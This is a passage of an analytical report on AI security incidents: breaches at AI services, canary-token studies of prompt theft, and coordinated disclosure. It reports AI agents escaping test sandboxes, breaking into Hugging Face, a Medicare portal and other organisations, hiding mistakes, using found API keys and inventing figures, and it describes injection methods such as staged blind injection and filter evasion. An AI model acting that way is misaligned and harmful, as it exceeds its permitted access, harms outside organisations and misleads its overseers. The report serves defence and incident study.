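| Shared ChatGPT chats, summer 2025 | Conversations | Unknown | Nearly 100,000 conversations | None reported |
| Shared Grok chats, summer 2025 | Conversations | Unknown | Over 370,000 conversations | None reported |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Customer records and the secrets in them | At least 11 days | Over 700 organisations potentially affected; 22 confirmed | Yes, large-scale theft |
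| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Developers' names, email addresses and locations | Unknown | Not published | Theft, but no reported use |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Passwords and cloud keys | About 45 minutes | 2,488 corporate domains in the stolen archive | Yes, theft of credentials |
| Shared Claude chats, July 2026 | Conversations and small applications | Unknown | Not published | None reported |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Passwords and cloud keys | Up to about two and a half hours | About 49,000 downloads; machines unknown | Yes, attackers tested stolen credentials |

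The causes of these breaches are largely not specific to AI. Web developers were dealing with guessable passwords, open databases and missing permission checks long before ChatGPT. Check Point said that the two LiteLLM flaws it reported belong to "well understood classes of security error". Some of the attackers also seem to have had little interest in AI, since they used the gateways to mine cryptocurrency, which they could have done on any powerful computer.

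These cases are therefore not evidence about prompt injection either way. The Drift incident, which affected 700 organisations, does not show that language models are insecure, because a calendar plug-in with the same tokens would have given the attackers the same access.

Chatbot conversations may well be more sensitive on average than data in other products, but nobody seems to have measured it. The usual argument is that AI products gather unusually sensitive data in one place, so an ordinary fault does more damage. Nolan argues that people use chatbots to think out loud about work, health and legal problems in a way they would not in a shared document. The leaked conversations partly support this. They include relationship troubles, confidential contracts and medical questions, often with enough context to identify the writer. However, an email account can hold equally private material.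 Journalists also pick the most striking examples, and 404 Media found many people asking for help with LinkedIn posts as well.

The argument about connected accounts is stronger. An assistant is more useful when it can read a user's mail, files and calendar, so vendors and customers have good reason to keep adding connections, and each one is another credential to steal. Other business software has the same problem, but AI is adding to it quickly. Gateways are an even clearer case because they exist only to manage access to models. The keys inside them are worth stealing partly because running models is expensive.

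AI tools can also put secrets in unexpected places. Help Net Security reports that LiteLLM, while investigating the October attack, found that Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in the text passing through the gateway. A gateway that kept logs could therefore store the token. LiteLLM at first thought its attacker had taken tokens from such logs. After further analysis, it gave a more conventional explanation for the first stolen token, but Claude Code's behaviour is still a risk for other users.

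In the confirmed thefts from Drift's customers and through LiteLLM, the attackers were mostly looking for credentials. The leaks that exposed the most personal conversations have led to no publicly known case of blackmail or fraud, possibly because such crimes are hard to trace to a particular leak, or because a password is quicker to turn into money than a stranger's medical worries. There is little evidence yet that criminals seek out chat logs, so the case for treating them as especially sensitive currently depends on the harm to people's privacy.

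## AI agents that entered outside systems without an attacker

Between April and July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. They did so while working on tasks from their own developers, mostly tests. No outsider had tampered with the agents or hidden instructions in what they read.

These were breaches, but many defences against prompt injection would not have prevented them. A filter that looks for an attacker's text, for example, would have found none. After an ordinary break-in, the victim investigates and the attacker keeps quiet. In these incidents, the company whose agent broke in had detailed records of what the agent did, and a victim who had noticed nothing could learn of the breach only from that company.

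### Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had reduced refusals and left out its usual filters to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents could install software through an internal service but were not supposed to reach the internet.

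The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out. They then used both credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, caught it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know which model was behind it. The company had already told law enforcement and had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

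During its investigation, Hugging Face's staff tried to use leading commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the vendors' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff used an open model on their own machines instead.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems started a separate investigation. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite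 detail of the story.

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, only a day after making the connection. Its own alert would probably have led it to Hugging Face even if Hugging Face had published nothing. However, OpenAI was seriously late in noticing what its agents were doing.

### The warnings that OpenAI missed

The agents had started leaving messages for one another in the internal software service in May. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around that date, an internal team saw the messages and the forbidden access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

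After the service crashed, responders found on 5 July that someone had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down, replaced credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about. OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these failures. OpenAI concedes some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI designed this improved monitoring after learning what to look for.

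OpenAI brought in several outsiders to examine the incident. CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's main findings. METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period included the attack but not the warnings of May and June, on which an independent view would have been especially useful.

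In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI had said they were trying to steal the answers to the test. METR also found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

OpenAI also publicly corrected its first statement. On 21 July it described one of the models as "pre-release". A week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release, and disclosed that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that correcting a statement is a failure of disclosure only if the change is made silently, without a date. He is right, since early reports of any complicated incident are likely to contain mistakes.

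### The Medicare portal

On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cybersecurity agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face intrusion. At the time, the agency did not know that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government server five weeks earlier.

An internal OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to files on a server that hosted a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States), the agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it got past the portal's restrictions and retrieved both public and non-public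 files.

Nobody in Australia noticed the incident. OpenAI found it during a review of billions of agent runs, which it had started partly because of Hugging Face, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September, at 2:42 a.m., OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and reported it to the Australian Signals Directorate the same day. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

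Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public when he spoke to reporters in New York on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes him criticising OpenAI for the delay and promising to investigate why government systems had missed the intrusion. The released messages show government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

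| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| OpenAI knew of its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the affected party | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learned of the breach | 16 July | 24 September |
| Who told the public first | Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents they were | The Australian government |

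OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach and at least another 29 to report it. The first delay is easier to excuse because OpenAI had so many runs to search. But by 12 August it knew of a way to control a government server without a password, and anyone else could have found the same flaw while OpenAI waited to report it. Emailing the report to a public inbox made matters worse. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email.

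The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI says the agent saw only aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The agent also created a small test file on the server. Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that it reached patient records. Investigators were still checking three other Australian systems when the breach became public, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*.

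### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Braddish, in *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing*, attributes this to a mistake that gave the model internet access. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that the faulty tests went back to April and that one model made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

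Anthropic disclosed the breaches before the press reported them, but three to four months after the earliest of these tests. The cause was simpler than at OpenAI, where the agents broke through a barrier that was missing in Anthropic's tests. Checking the network settings before a test would probably have prevented the Anthropic breaches but not the attack on Hugging Face.

Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

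In other cases, the press or another outsider reported the events before the company did. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that OpenAI officials had known about it and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* says that OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, only after others had made it public.

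These accounts reveal little about how often agents misbehave because they omit the runs in which nothing went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides one of the few counts, reporting 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). An unsanctioned action need not be a break-in, so 8% is not an estimate of how often agents enter outside systems. OpenAI says incidents involving the institute were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

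### How far the tests bear on products in use

The Hugging Face attack is a poor guide to what a customer's agent will do, because OpenAI had asked the models to exploit security flaws, removed safeguards and mostly used a research prototype. After the incident, OpenAI ran the same kind of test using ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions in its coding product, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

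These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, and a hundredfold reduction may still leave many incidents if customers run enough agents. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a product rather than a prototype. On 19 July, agents using another internal model regained administrator control of the software service inside OpenAI. That model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next product, but the later stages of its training were different.

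The Medicare case is more worrying for ordinary users because the agent was doing research, and a customer could easily ask for the same figures. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case is not direct evidence about a product. But it shows that an agent can break into a system even when its task is unrelated to hacking. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a milder case, in which a model looking for earnings figures searched for exposed API keys and used them without permission. It still could not get the figures, so it made them up.

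OpenAI offers its customers monitoring that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the monitoring can miss problems and recommends that a person approve consequential actions. The review is also asynchronous, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor responds.

### OpenAI's reporting scheme

OpenAI promised a reporting standard after the new press reports about its agents, and published it on 16 September. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers cases of "misalignment", which OpenAI defines broadly as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff then investigate it and decide whether to publish it.

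Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that may require OpenAI to notify an outside party, have no fixed timetable. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident would have been one of these, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The scheme therefore sets no deadline for the cases where one matters most. Some flexibility is reasonable, because publishing a flaw before the victim has fixed it could help attackers, but that is no reason to delay telling the victim.

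OpenAI released six reports with the framework. They include cases of models hiding their mistakes, inserting instructions into summaries of their own work and uploading files without permission. One case dated from October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", and said the six reports were not a complete list.

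The Medicare breach was not among them, although OpenAI had known about it for at least five weeks. Leaving it out that day was reasonable because Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only the day before. OpenAI could probably have included the case if it had told the agency in August.

The scheme is voluntary, and its main weakness is that the company whose agents caused an incident also decides whether to disclose it. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that notifying victims was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it. On 10 November, the Australian government said it would introduce such a law, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

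## How incidents are discovered

Hugging Face's monitoring detected OpenAI's agents, but Services Australia learned of its breach from an email. Who discovers an incident depends largely on who holds the records of it, and in AI applications that is often a company other than the victim.

### Who notices first

Outside researchers find many of the exposed systems, because anyone can search the internet for them with little effort. Wiz found DeepSeek's database this way. Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* describes a similar discovery in April 2025, when its researchers found an open server belonging to Vyro AI, a Pakistani maker of chatbots and image generators. The server exposed 116 GB of live logs, including users' prompts and the tokens that keep users logged in. Search engines for internet-connected devices had listed it since mid-February, so criminals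 had about two months to find it before the researchers did. The server held only a few days of logs at a time, so anyone who had kept copying them would have collected far more than 116 GB.

A vendor's own monitoring works best when an attack makes a program do something it has no normal reason to do. In the LiteLLM intrusion described earlier, Microsoft traced the theft to the gateway because its records showed the gateway's process starting a command shell. An attack that makes an assistant read a mailbox and open a web address gives no such signal, because the assistant does both in normal use.

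Companies also depend on their suppliers to notice breaches. Mixpanel discovered its breach on 9 November 2025, and OpenAI received the affected data 16 days later, according to Techzine's *OpenAI sees API data breach via Mixpanel hack*.

Firms that scan software packages are faster, but they see only what attackers publish. StepSecurity flagged the altered Cline release within 14 minutes. Users sometimes discover incidents by luck. One of the malicious LiteLLM packages crashed in a code editor in March, and people on Reddit came across shared Claude conversations in Google results. Journalists have mostly revealed incidents that a company already knew about, such as the takeover of the German wiki by OpenAI's agents.

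Some attackers reveal themselves because they want attention. The Instagram hackers posted a video of their method and defaced famous accounts, and someone wrote to Adnan Khan claiming to have Cline's publishing credentials. An attacker who is secretly reading a company's email has every reason to stay hidden.

### What it would take to prove an injection

Suppose a company's confidential forecast reaches a competitor, and the company suspects its email assistant. An investigator would need several records, usually held by different organisations, to trace the theft to an injected instruction.

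| Record | What it would establish | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| The full text given to the model, with the source of each part | A stranger's instructions reached the model | The application's vendor |
| The model's output, including the contents of its tool calls | The model did what the instructions asked | The application's vendor |
| Requests to outside addresses | Private data left, and where it went | Whoever runs the computer that made the request |
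| The original email, web page or file | Who planted the instructions, and when | The customer or an outside website |
| Times and identifiers common to all of these | The records describe the same event | The application's vendor |

The record of outgoing requests can show that data leaked, but a software bug or a careless employee could have produced the same request. Even a full set of records shows only that the model received the suspicious instructions and then took the actions they described. An investigator could test whether the instructions caused the actions by running the same prompt with and without them, several times each because a model's answers vary. This works only if the vendor still runs the same version of the model.

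Companies often don't keep the model's input and output. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes how the security company Permiso investigated thieves who used stolen credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, to run models on Bedrock at the victims' expense. AWS's logs left out prompts and answers by default at the time, and none of the victims had switched on full logging, so they could not see what the thieves were doing. Permiso switched on logging for a test key of its own and posted the key on GitHub. Within minutes somebody was using it for a sexual role-play service, which made over 75,000 successful requests in two days.

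Full logging creates a different risk, because the logs contain every secret that users put in their prompts. Vyro AI's leak consisted of such logs. Many business customers therefore choose "zero data retention", a setting under which the provider promises not to store their requests. They then lose the record that might later prove a theft. A vendor could instead log which documents the model read and which tools it called, without the full text. That seems a reasonable compromise, although the injected instruction would be lost if the attacker deleted the document containing it.

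Customers have even less evidence when data leaves from the vendor's own servers. In an attack like ShadowLeak, an employer monitoring its network sees only an encrypted connection between an employee's computer and ChatGPT. The employer's mail service might record that ChatGPT had read some messages, but the employee had asked it to. If an intruder inside the hosting company copies prompts as they arrive, the customer may see nothing odd, because the answer comes back as usual.

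### Searching the public web for injected text

Some researchers search for attacks instead of waiting for a victim to notice one. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google's threat intelligence staff searched for known patterns of injection text in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. They then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives. Google found that most of the text that looked like an injection came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

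SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes instructions that site owners had written for visiting AI assistants. Some were pranks, such as telling assistants to tweet like a baby bird. Other site owners tried to keep AI systems away by claiming that their pages were dangerous, and some told assistants to describe their company as the best. Some instructions were helpful notes on how to summarise the page.

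A smaller group of pages was malicious. Some contained instructions for assistants to collect passwords and IP addresses and email them to the attacker, and others contained instructions to delete every file on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work. It saw little use of the more advanced techniques for stealing data that researchers had published in 2025.

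Google repeated the search on several versions of the archive and found that malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. The percentage doesn't show how many pages were involved, which could have risen from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Each version of the archive also covers a somewhat different set of pages, which could explain part of the change.

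The search finds attempted injections but cannot show whether they succeeded, because an agent that obeys instructions on a page leaves no trace there. It also misses injections that don't resemble known ones, such as the one in the ShadowLeak email.

Google searched a public archive, so it could not find the attacks that would worry a company most, those aimed at a particular company through private emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. It also left out social media, which it is studying separately. The finding that attackers are unsophisticated is therefore fairly good evidence about the open web in early 2026 but weak evidence about anything else. The finding also predates Proofpoint's report of injection tools for sale by five months.

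### Watching attackers on decoy systems

A honeypot can show whether an attack works, at least against a decoy. For *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, Wiz set up decoys of LiteLLM, Langflow, Ollama and several other programs for running models and building agents.

Many of the attacks were conventional, although the attackers knew the software well. LiteLLM has a feature for testing connections to outside tools, and attackers used it to run a command that installed cryptocurrency mining software. The command then sent the reply a real tool would have sent, so the test appeared to succeed. It also deleted the installation files while the miner kept running in memory. Other attackers read LiteLLM's master key from memory, where an ordinary search for password files would not find it. One attacker hid a miner in a folder with the same name as Claude Code's settings folder, which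 an administrator could easily overlook.

Wiz also reports what it calls blind prompt injection, against four programs including LangChain and Flowise. The attacker cannot see what the agent does with a prompt, so the attack proceeds in stages:

1. The attacker sends a prompt telling the agent to run a command that looks up an internet address under the attacker's control.
2. If the agent can run commands and obeys, the lookup reaches the attacker's server. The address contains a code that identifies the target.
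3. The attacker now knows that the agent is vulnerable, and has it fetch further commands from Pastebin, a text-sharing site. These commands therefore never appear in the application's logs.
4. In the successful cases, the commands installed mining software.

Wiz recorded which programs started which commands, but it did not capture any of the prompts. If it had, this would be some of the best evidence that criminals routinely use prompt injection. Wiz instead used published attack guides to write an example of a prompt that could have caused the commands. It clearly labels the example as a reconstruction, but a reader who saw it without the label could easily mistake it for a prompt from a real attack.

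The missing prompts matter because an ordinary flaw that lets an outsider run code can leave much the same trace as prompt injection. In both cases, the AI program starts a command shell, which looks up the attacker's address. Attackers were already using such flaws elsewhere in Wiz's decoys. Prompt injection is a plausible explanation, and Wiz knows its own decoys best, but I'd want to see the prompts before counting these as confirmed injections. Wiz could settle the question by repeating the study with every prompt logged.

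Wiz also gives no totals, so readers cannot tell whether it saw blind injection a handful of times or thousands. Its decoys had no real users or mailboxes, and they attracted people who scan the internet for badly protected servers. The decoys therefore do not measure how often anyone attacks an office assistant that only employees can log in to.

Planting fake credentials in a decoy gives clearer evidence, because the thief has to come back and use them. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a visitor who posed as a web crawler called GrokBot and took 53 planted AWS credentials over six days. Within ten seconds of each theft, the visitor tried to use the credential to run the cheapest model on Bedrock, so the process must have been automated.

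### Two million prompts with planted secrets

Dragos, a company that mainly protects industrial systems, took the idea further by planting secrets in prompts. Its chief research officer, HD Moore, who created Metasploit, a tool for testing whether attackers can break into a system, published the results on 19 November 2026. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three breaches at AI providers, as well as stolen prompts and ignored privacy settings.

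From July to November, Moore's team sent nearly 2 million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained canary tokens, which are decoy secrets that reveal when somebody has read them. The tokens were unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty AWS accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

The method depends on using each token only once. Dragos put each token, a working AWS key, in a single request to a single provider and could later look up which request it was. Nobody could guess the key, so anyone who used it must have seen that request or got the key from someone who had. This narrows the leak to the companies that handled the request, though it doesn't identify the thief.

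A request may pass through several companies. A customer can send it to a router, a service that offers many models through one account. The router passes it to a reseller, which passes it to a company with the computers to run the model. Any of them could have leaked the token. To find out which, Moore sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and checked whether anyone later used the secrets sent through each route, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, a summary of Ars Technica's report. If people repeatedly use tokens sent through one reseller but never those sent through another, the first reseller is probably the source. Dragos itself is unlikely to have leaked the tokens, since that would have exposed tokens from every route.

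Dragos found signs of intruders at three hosting providers, and reportedly none of them knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys planted as bait. They tried some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more passwords and attempted to add users so that they could return. The keys eventually appeared in tens of thousands of requests to AWS.

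UA.News reports that the provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before the model ran, so Moore concluded that somebody was copying data as it entered the provider's systems. An investigator who looked only at the model's records would have missed those requests.

The providers were also handling requests from real customers, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too. This is a strong inference, because the attackers took all of Dragos's requests and presumably couldn't tell which requests were bait.

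### Leaks without a break-in

Some of the other leaks happened without a break-in. Resellers on one marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts using its standard logging tools, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Moore concluded that some resellers had passed the data to people who later used the planted credentials.

Systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory also opened the secret links in more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for requests with a setting that forbade data collection or retention. These visits do not prove that anyone stored the prompts, because software can open a link automatically to check it for malware. A late visit is much better evidence of storage. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that someone in China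 opened one link 24 days after Dragos had sent it, and that several other devices opened it afterwards, so somebody had evidently kept the prompt, or at least the link.

A customer's privacy setting may have little effect once a request moves on to another company. Moore told Cybernews that such a setting "only binds the first hop". The customer may not know who the later companies are. Dragos used error messages and image requests to map about 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system it could not identify, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*.

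### What OpenRouter and the providers replied

OpenRouter, one of the largest routers, responded on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) states that the findings showed no breach of the company's own systems. OpenRouter had removed three providers, notified all potentially affected customers, and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer particular models), some only as a precaution. It plans to run similar canary tests continuously and to check whether providers forward requests elsewhere.

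Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the three removed providers. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. But OpenRouter's statement lists these three only as providers that have published security notices, and adds that not every affected provider has published one.

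The notices describe very different events. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) reports the theft of customers' prompts from June and July. The company had saved samples of the prompts for testing, and one of its own AI coding agents put the password to them in a public GitHub project. An outsider used the password to download the samples. According to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), the samples included five of the planted credentials. Together AI found them in its own stolen data, which is good confirmation that the method works.

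According to ENTER.CO, Phala said an attacker had compromised a server handling requests from OpenRouter on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. Those dates fit the largest theft Dragos reported, but they don't prove it was the same incident. Novita said a configuration mistake had sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself between 28 May and 11 November. That was not a break-in, so it would be wrong to treat the three notices as admissions from the three hacked hosts.

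### Why the result does not describe the largest providers

The Dragos breaches were at hosting companies that customers often reach through a router, and the other leaks involved resellers and forwarded requests. These incidents are not evidence of similar thefts at first-tier providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose customers can buy access directly. As Techno-Science points out, the study does not show that all AI providers leak conversations.

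VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers tested 28 paid and 400 free routers, services that pass messages between a user's software and a model. Seventeen of the free routers, or about 4%, touched AWS credentials that the researchers had planted. Nine routers, one of them paid, inserted malicious code into the commands that a model sent back to the user's software.

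Moore advises customers to run models on their own machines or, failing that, to buy directly from a major provider. This is a sensible way to reduce exposure, since every additional company is another place where someone can copy a prompt, but it isn't evidence that the major providers are secure. Canary tokens can miss a theft. An intruder who wants source code or business plans may ignore the AWS keys, and a careful one may suspect that they are bait. At least three hosts were therefore compromised among the services that Dragos tested, but that count can't be turned into a rate for the industry. Customers of any provider can run a small version of the test by planting a few fake credentials in their prompts and treating any use of them as a breach.

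## How flaws are reported to vendors and made public

Most of the demonstrated attacks described so far became public through coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately to the vendor before publishing it. In the meantime, the vendor tries to reproduce the attack, decides whether it reveals a vulnerability and works on a fix. It may also pay a bounty and assign a CVE number. Researchers and software companies developed this routine for bugs that behave the same way every time and that a patch removes for good, but prompt injections often vary from one attempt to the next and remain possible after a patch.

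### Finding someone to tell

The security company Tenable discovered that a filename could be used for prompt injection in Copilot Chat, GitHub's coding assistant. According to the timeline in Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, the company first asked GitHub for a security contact on 9 July 2025. GitHub replied that reports had to go through HackerOne, a bounty platform, which Tenable said it could not use. On 6 August, Tenable noticed that GitHub had published the product's source code, with instructions to report flaws to Microsoft, GitHub's owner. Microsoft opened a case the same day. Tenable had spent four weeks trying to find out where to report the flaw, a shorter delay than the five weeks in which Adnan Khan heard almost nothing from Cline.

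AI tools now write many of the reports that vendors receive. More than 700 people registered for a forum on the subject in July 2026. Many of them handled incoming reports for a living, and they complained of duplicates, false positives and invented findings (CVE Program, 2026). One speaker said that long AI-generated reports can make real flaws harder to assess. Another said that companies find a flaw themselves and then receive the same finding from outsiders months later. These complaints were about software in general, but the same teams often handle reports about AI products, so the volume of reports probably explains some slow replies.

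### Reproducing an attack that works some of the time

The vendor, or a platform that screens reports for it, first tries to repeat the attack. An ordinary bug usually gives the same result for the same input, but a language model's output varies between runs, so an attack that worked for the finder may fail for the person checking it. If an attack works 10% of the time and they try it three times, there is a 73% chance that all three attempts will fail.

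Researchers have a strong incentive to make an attack reliable before or soon after they report it. Radware reported ZombieAgent, its second attack on ChatGPT, through the bounty platform BugCrowd on 26 September 2025. BugCrowd asked for more details within two hours. On 29 September, Radware sent an improved version that it said worked every time, and BugCrowd reproduced it the next day.

The safety bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026 accepts third-party prompt injections only if they work at least half the time. A threshold excludes flukes and saves a lot of wasted effort. But half is high for an attack that is so easy to repeat, and a simple early version of ShadowLeak, Radware's first attack on ChatGPT, would barely have qualified.

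The product may also change while the vendor reviews the report. Adversa AI, which used encrypted instructions to attack Grok, had used a related technique to get forbidden content out of Google's Gemini. It never reported this to Google, but the technique's success rate fell sharply between June and August 2026. Adversa AI could not tell whether Google had changed its filters, its model or both. Google may have weakened the attack without knowing about it, so a later update could make it more effective again.

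### "As designed"

Vendors sometimes reproduce an attack and then decline to call it a vulnerability. A clear case involves ServiceNow, whose software many large companies use to handle support requests. Its AI agents can pass work to one another. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni put a sentence in a support ticket telling any AI agent that read it to email him data from someone else's ticket. The first agent passed the work to others that could read customer records and send email, and together they emailed him the data.

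ServiceNow told Costello that the system was operating "as designed", according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. The company updated its documentation, emailed customers about the risk and credited him, but left the feature on by default. When AppOmni reported a more conventional flaw, which let an attacker who knew a ServiceNow user's email address impersonate that user, the company fixed it quickly.

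ServiceNow's answer is defensible. The agents had the permissions of whoever had triggered them, often an administrator, and they used those permissions to read tickets, call other agents and send email, as they were designed to do. No access check failed, so there was no faulty code to correct. Costello himself thinks the only real fix is to have a person approve the agents' actions, and he accepts that this would remove much of the benefit of automation. Customers can weigh that trade-off once they know about it.

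Costello replies that customers should at least have to switch the feature on. He has the better argument, because customers who miss the email will be left with the default setting. "As designed" is also a weak reason for saying that there is no vulnerability, since the design itself can be the flaw. The CVE Program's definition includes conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy, and very few companies would have a policy of letting the author of one ticket read another person's.

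Microsoft had a stronger case when it turned down four reports about Copilot from the engineer John Russell. He had extracted the assistant's system prompt by direct and indirect injection, got a blocked file type past the upload filter by encoding the file as text, and run commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment. TecnetOne, a security company, reports that Microsoft applied its published criteria and found that the reported behavior crossed no security boundary, because the effects stayed within the user's own session and gave no access to anyone else's data.

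Russell objected that Anthropic's Claude rejected the same inputs, so Microsoft could not blame the flaws on a limitation of all language models. That is a good argument that Copilot's filters could be better, but it does not show whom the flaws would hurt. OWASP similarly considers leaked system prompts dangerous mainly when they contain secrets or when the application relies on them to enforce its security rules.

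Other refusals are harder to defend. Microsoft told Tenable that the filename attack was not a security issue because Workspace Trust, which prompts developers to say whether they trust a project, should mitigate it. That safeguard relies on developers guessing that a filename can contain instructions.

xAI's refusal was worse. Johann Rehberger reported that Grok could leak users' data through injected instructions and answered the company's questions for weeks. xAI then closed every issue as "Informational", as Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, noted with some dismay. When Rehberger found another way to do it, xAI closed that ticket as well and claimed that the flaw had no practical impact. According to Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, the attack worked at the first attempt on three volunteers. Since the first report, xAI had also added each user's name,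 handle and region to the system prompt, which gave an attacker more to steal. Leaking another person's chat messages would be a vulnerability under Microsoft's criteria and almost anyone else's.

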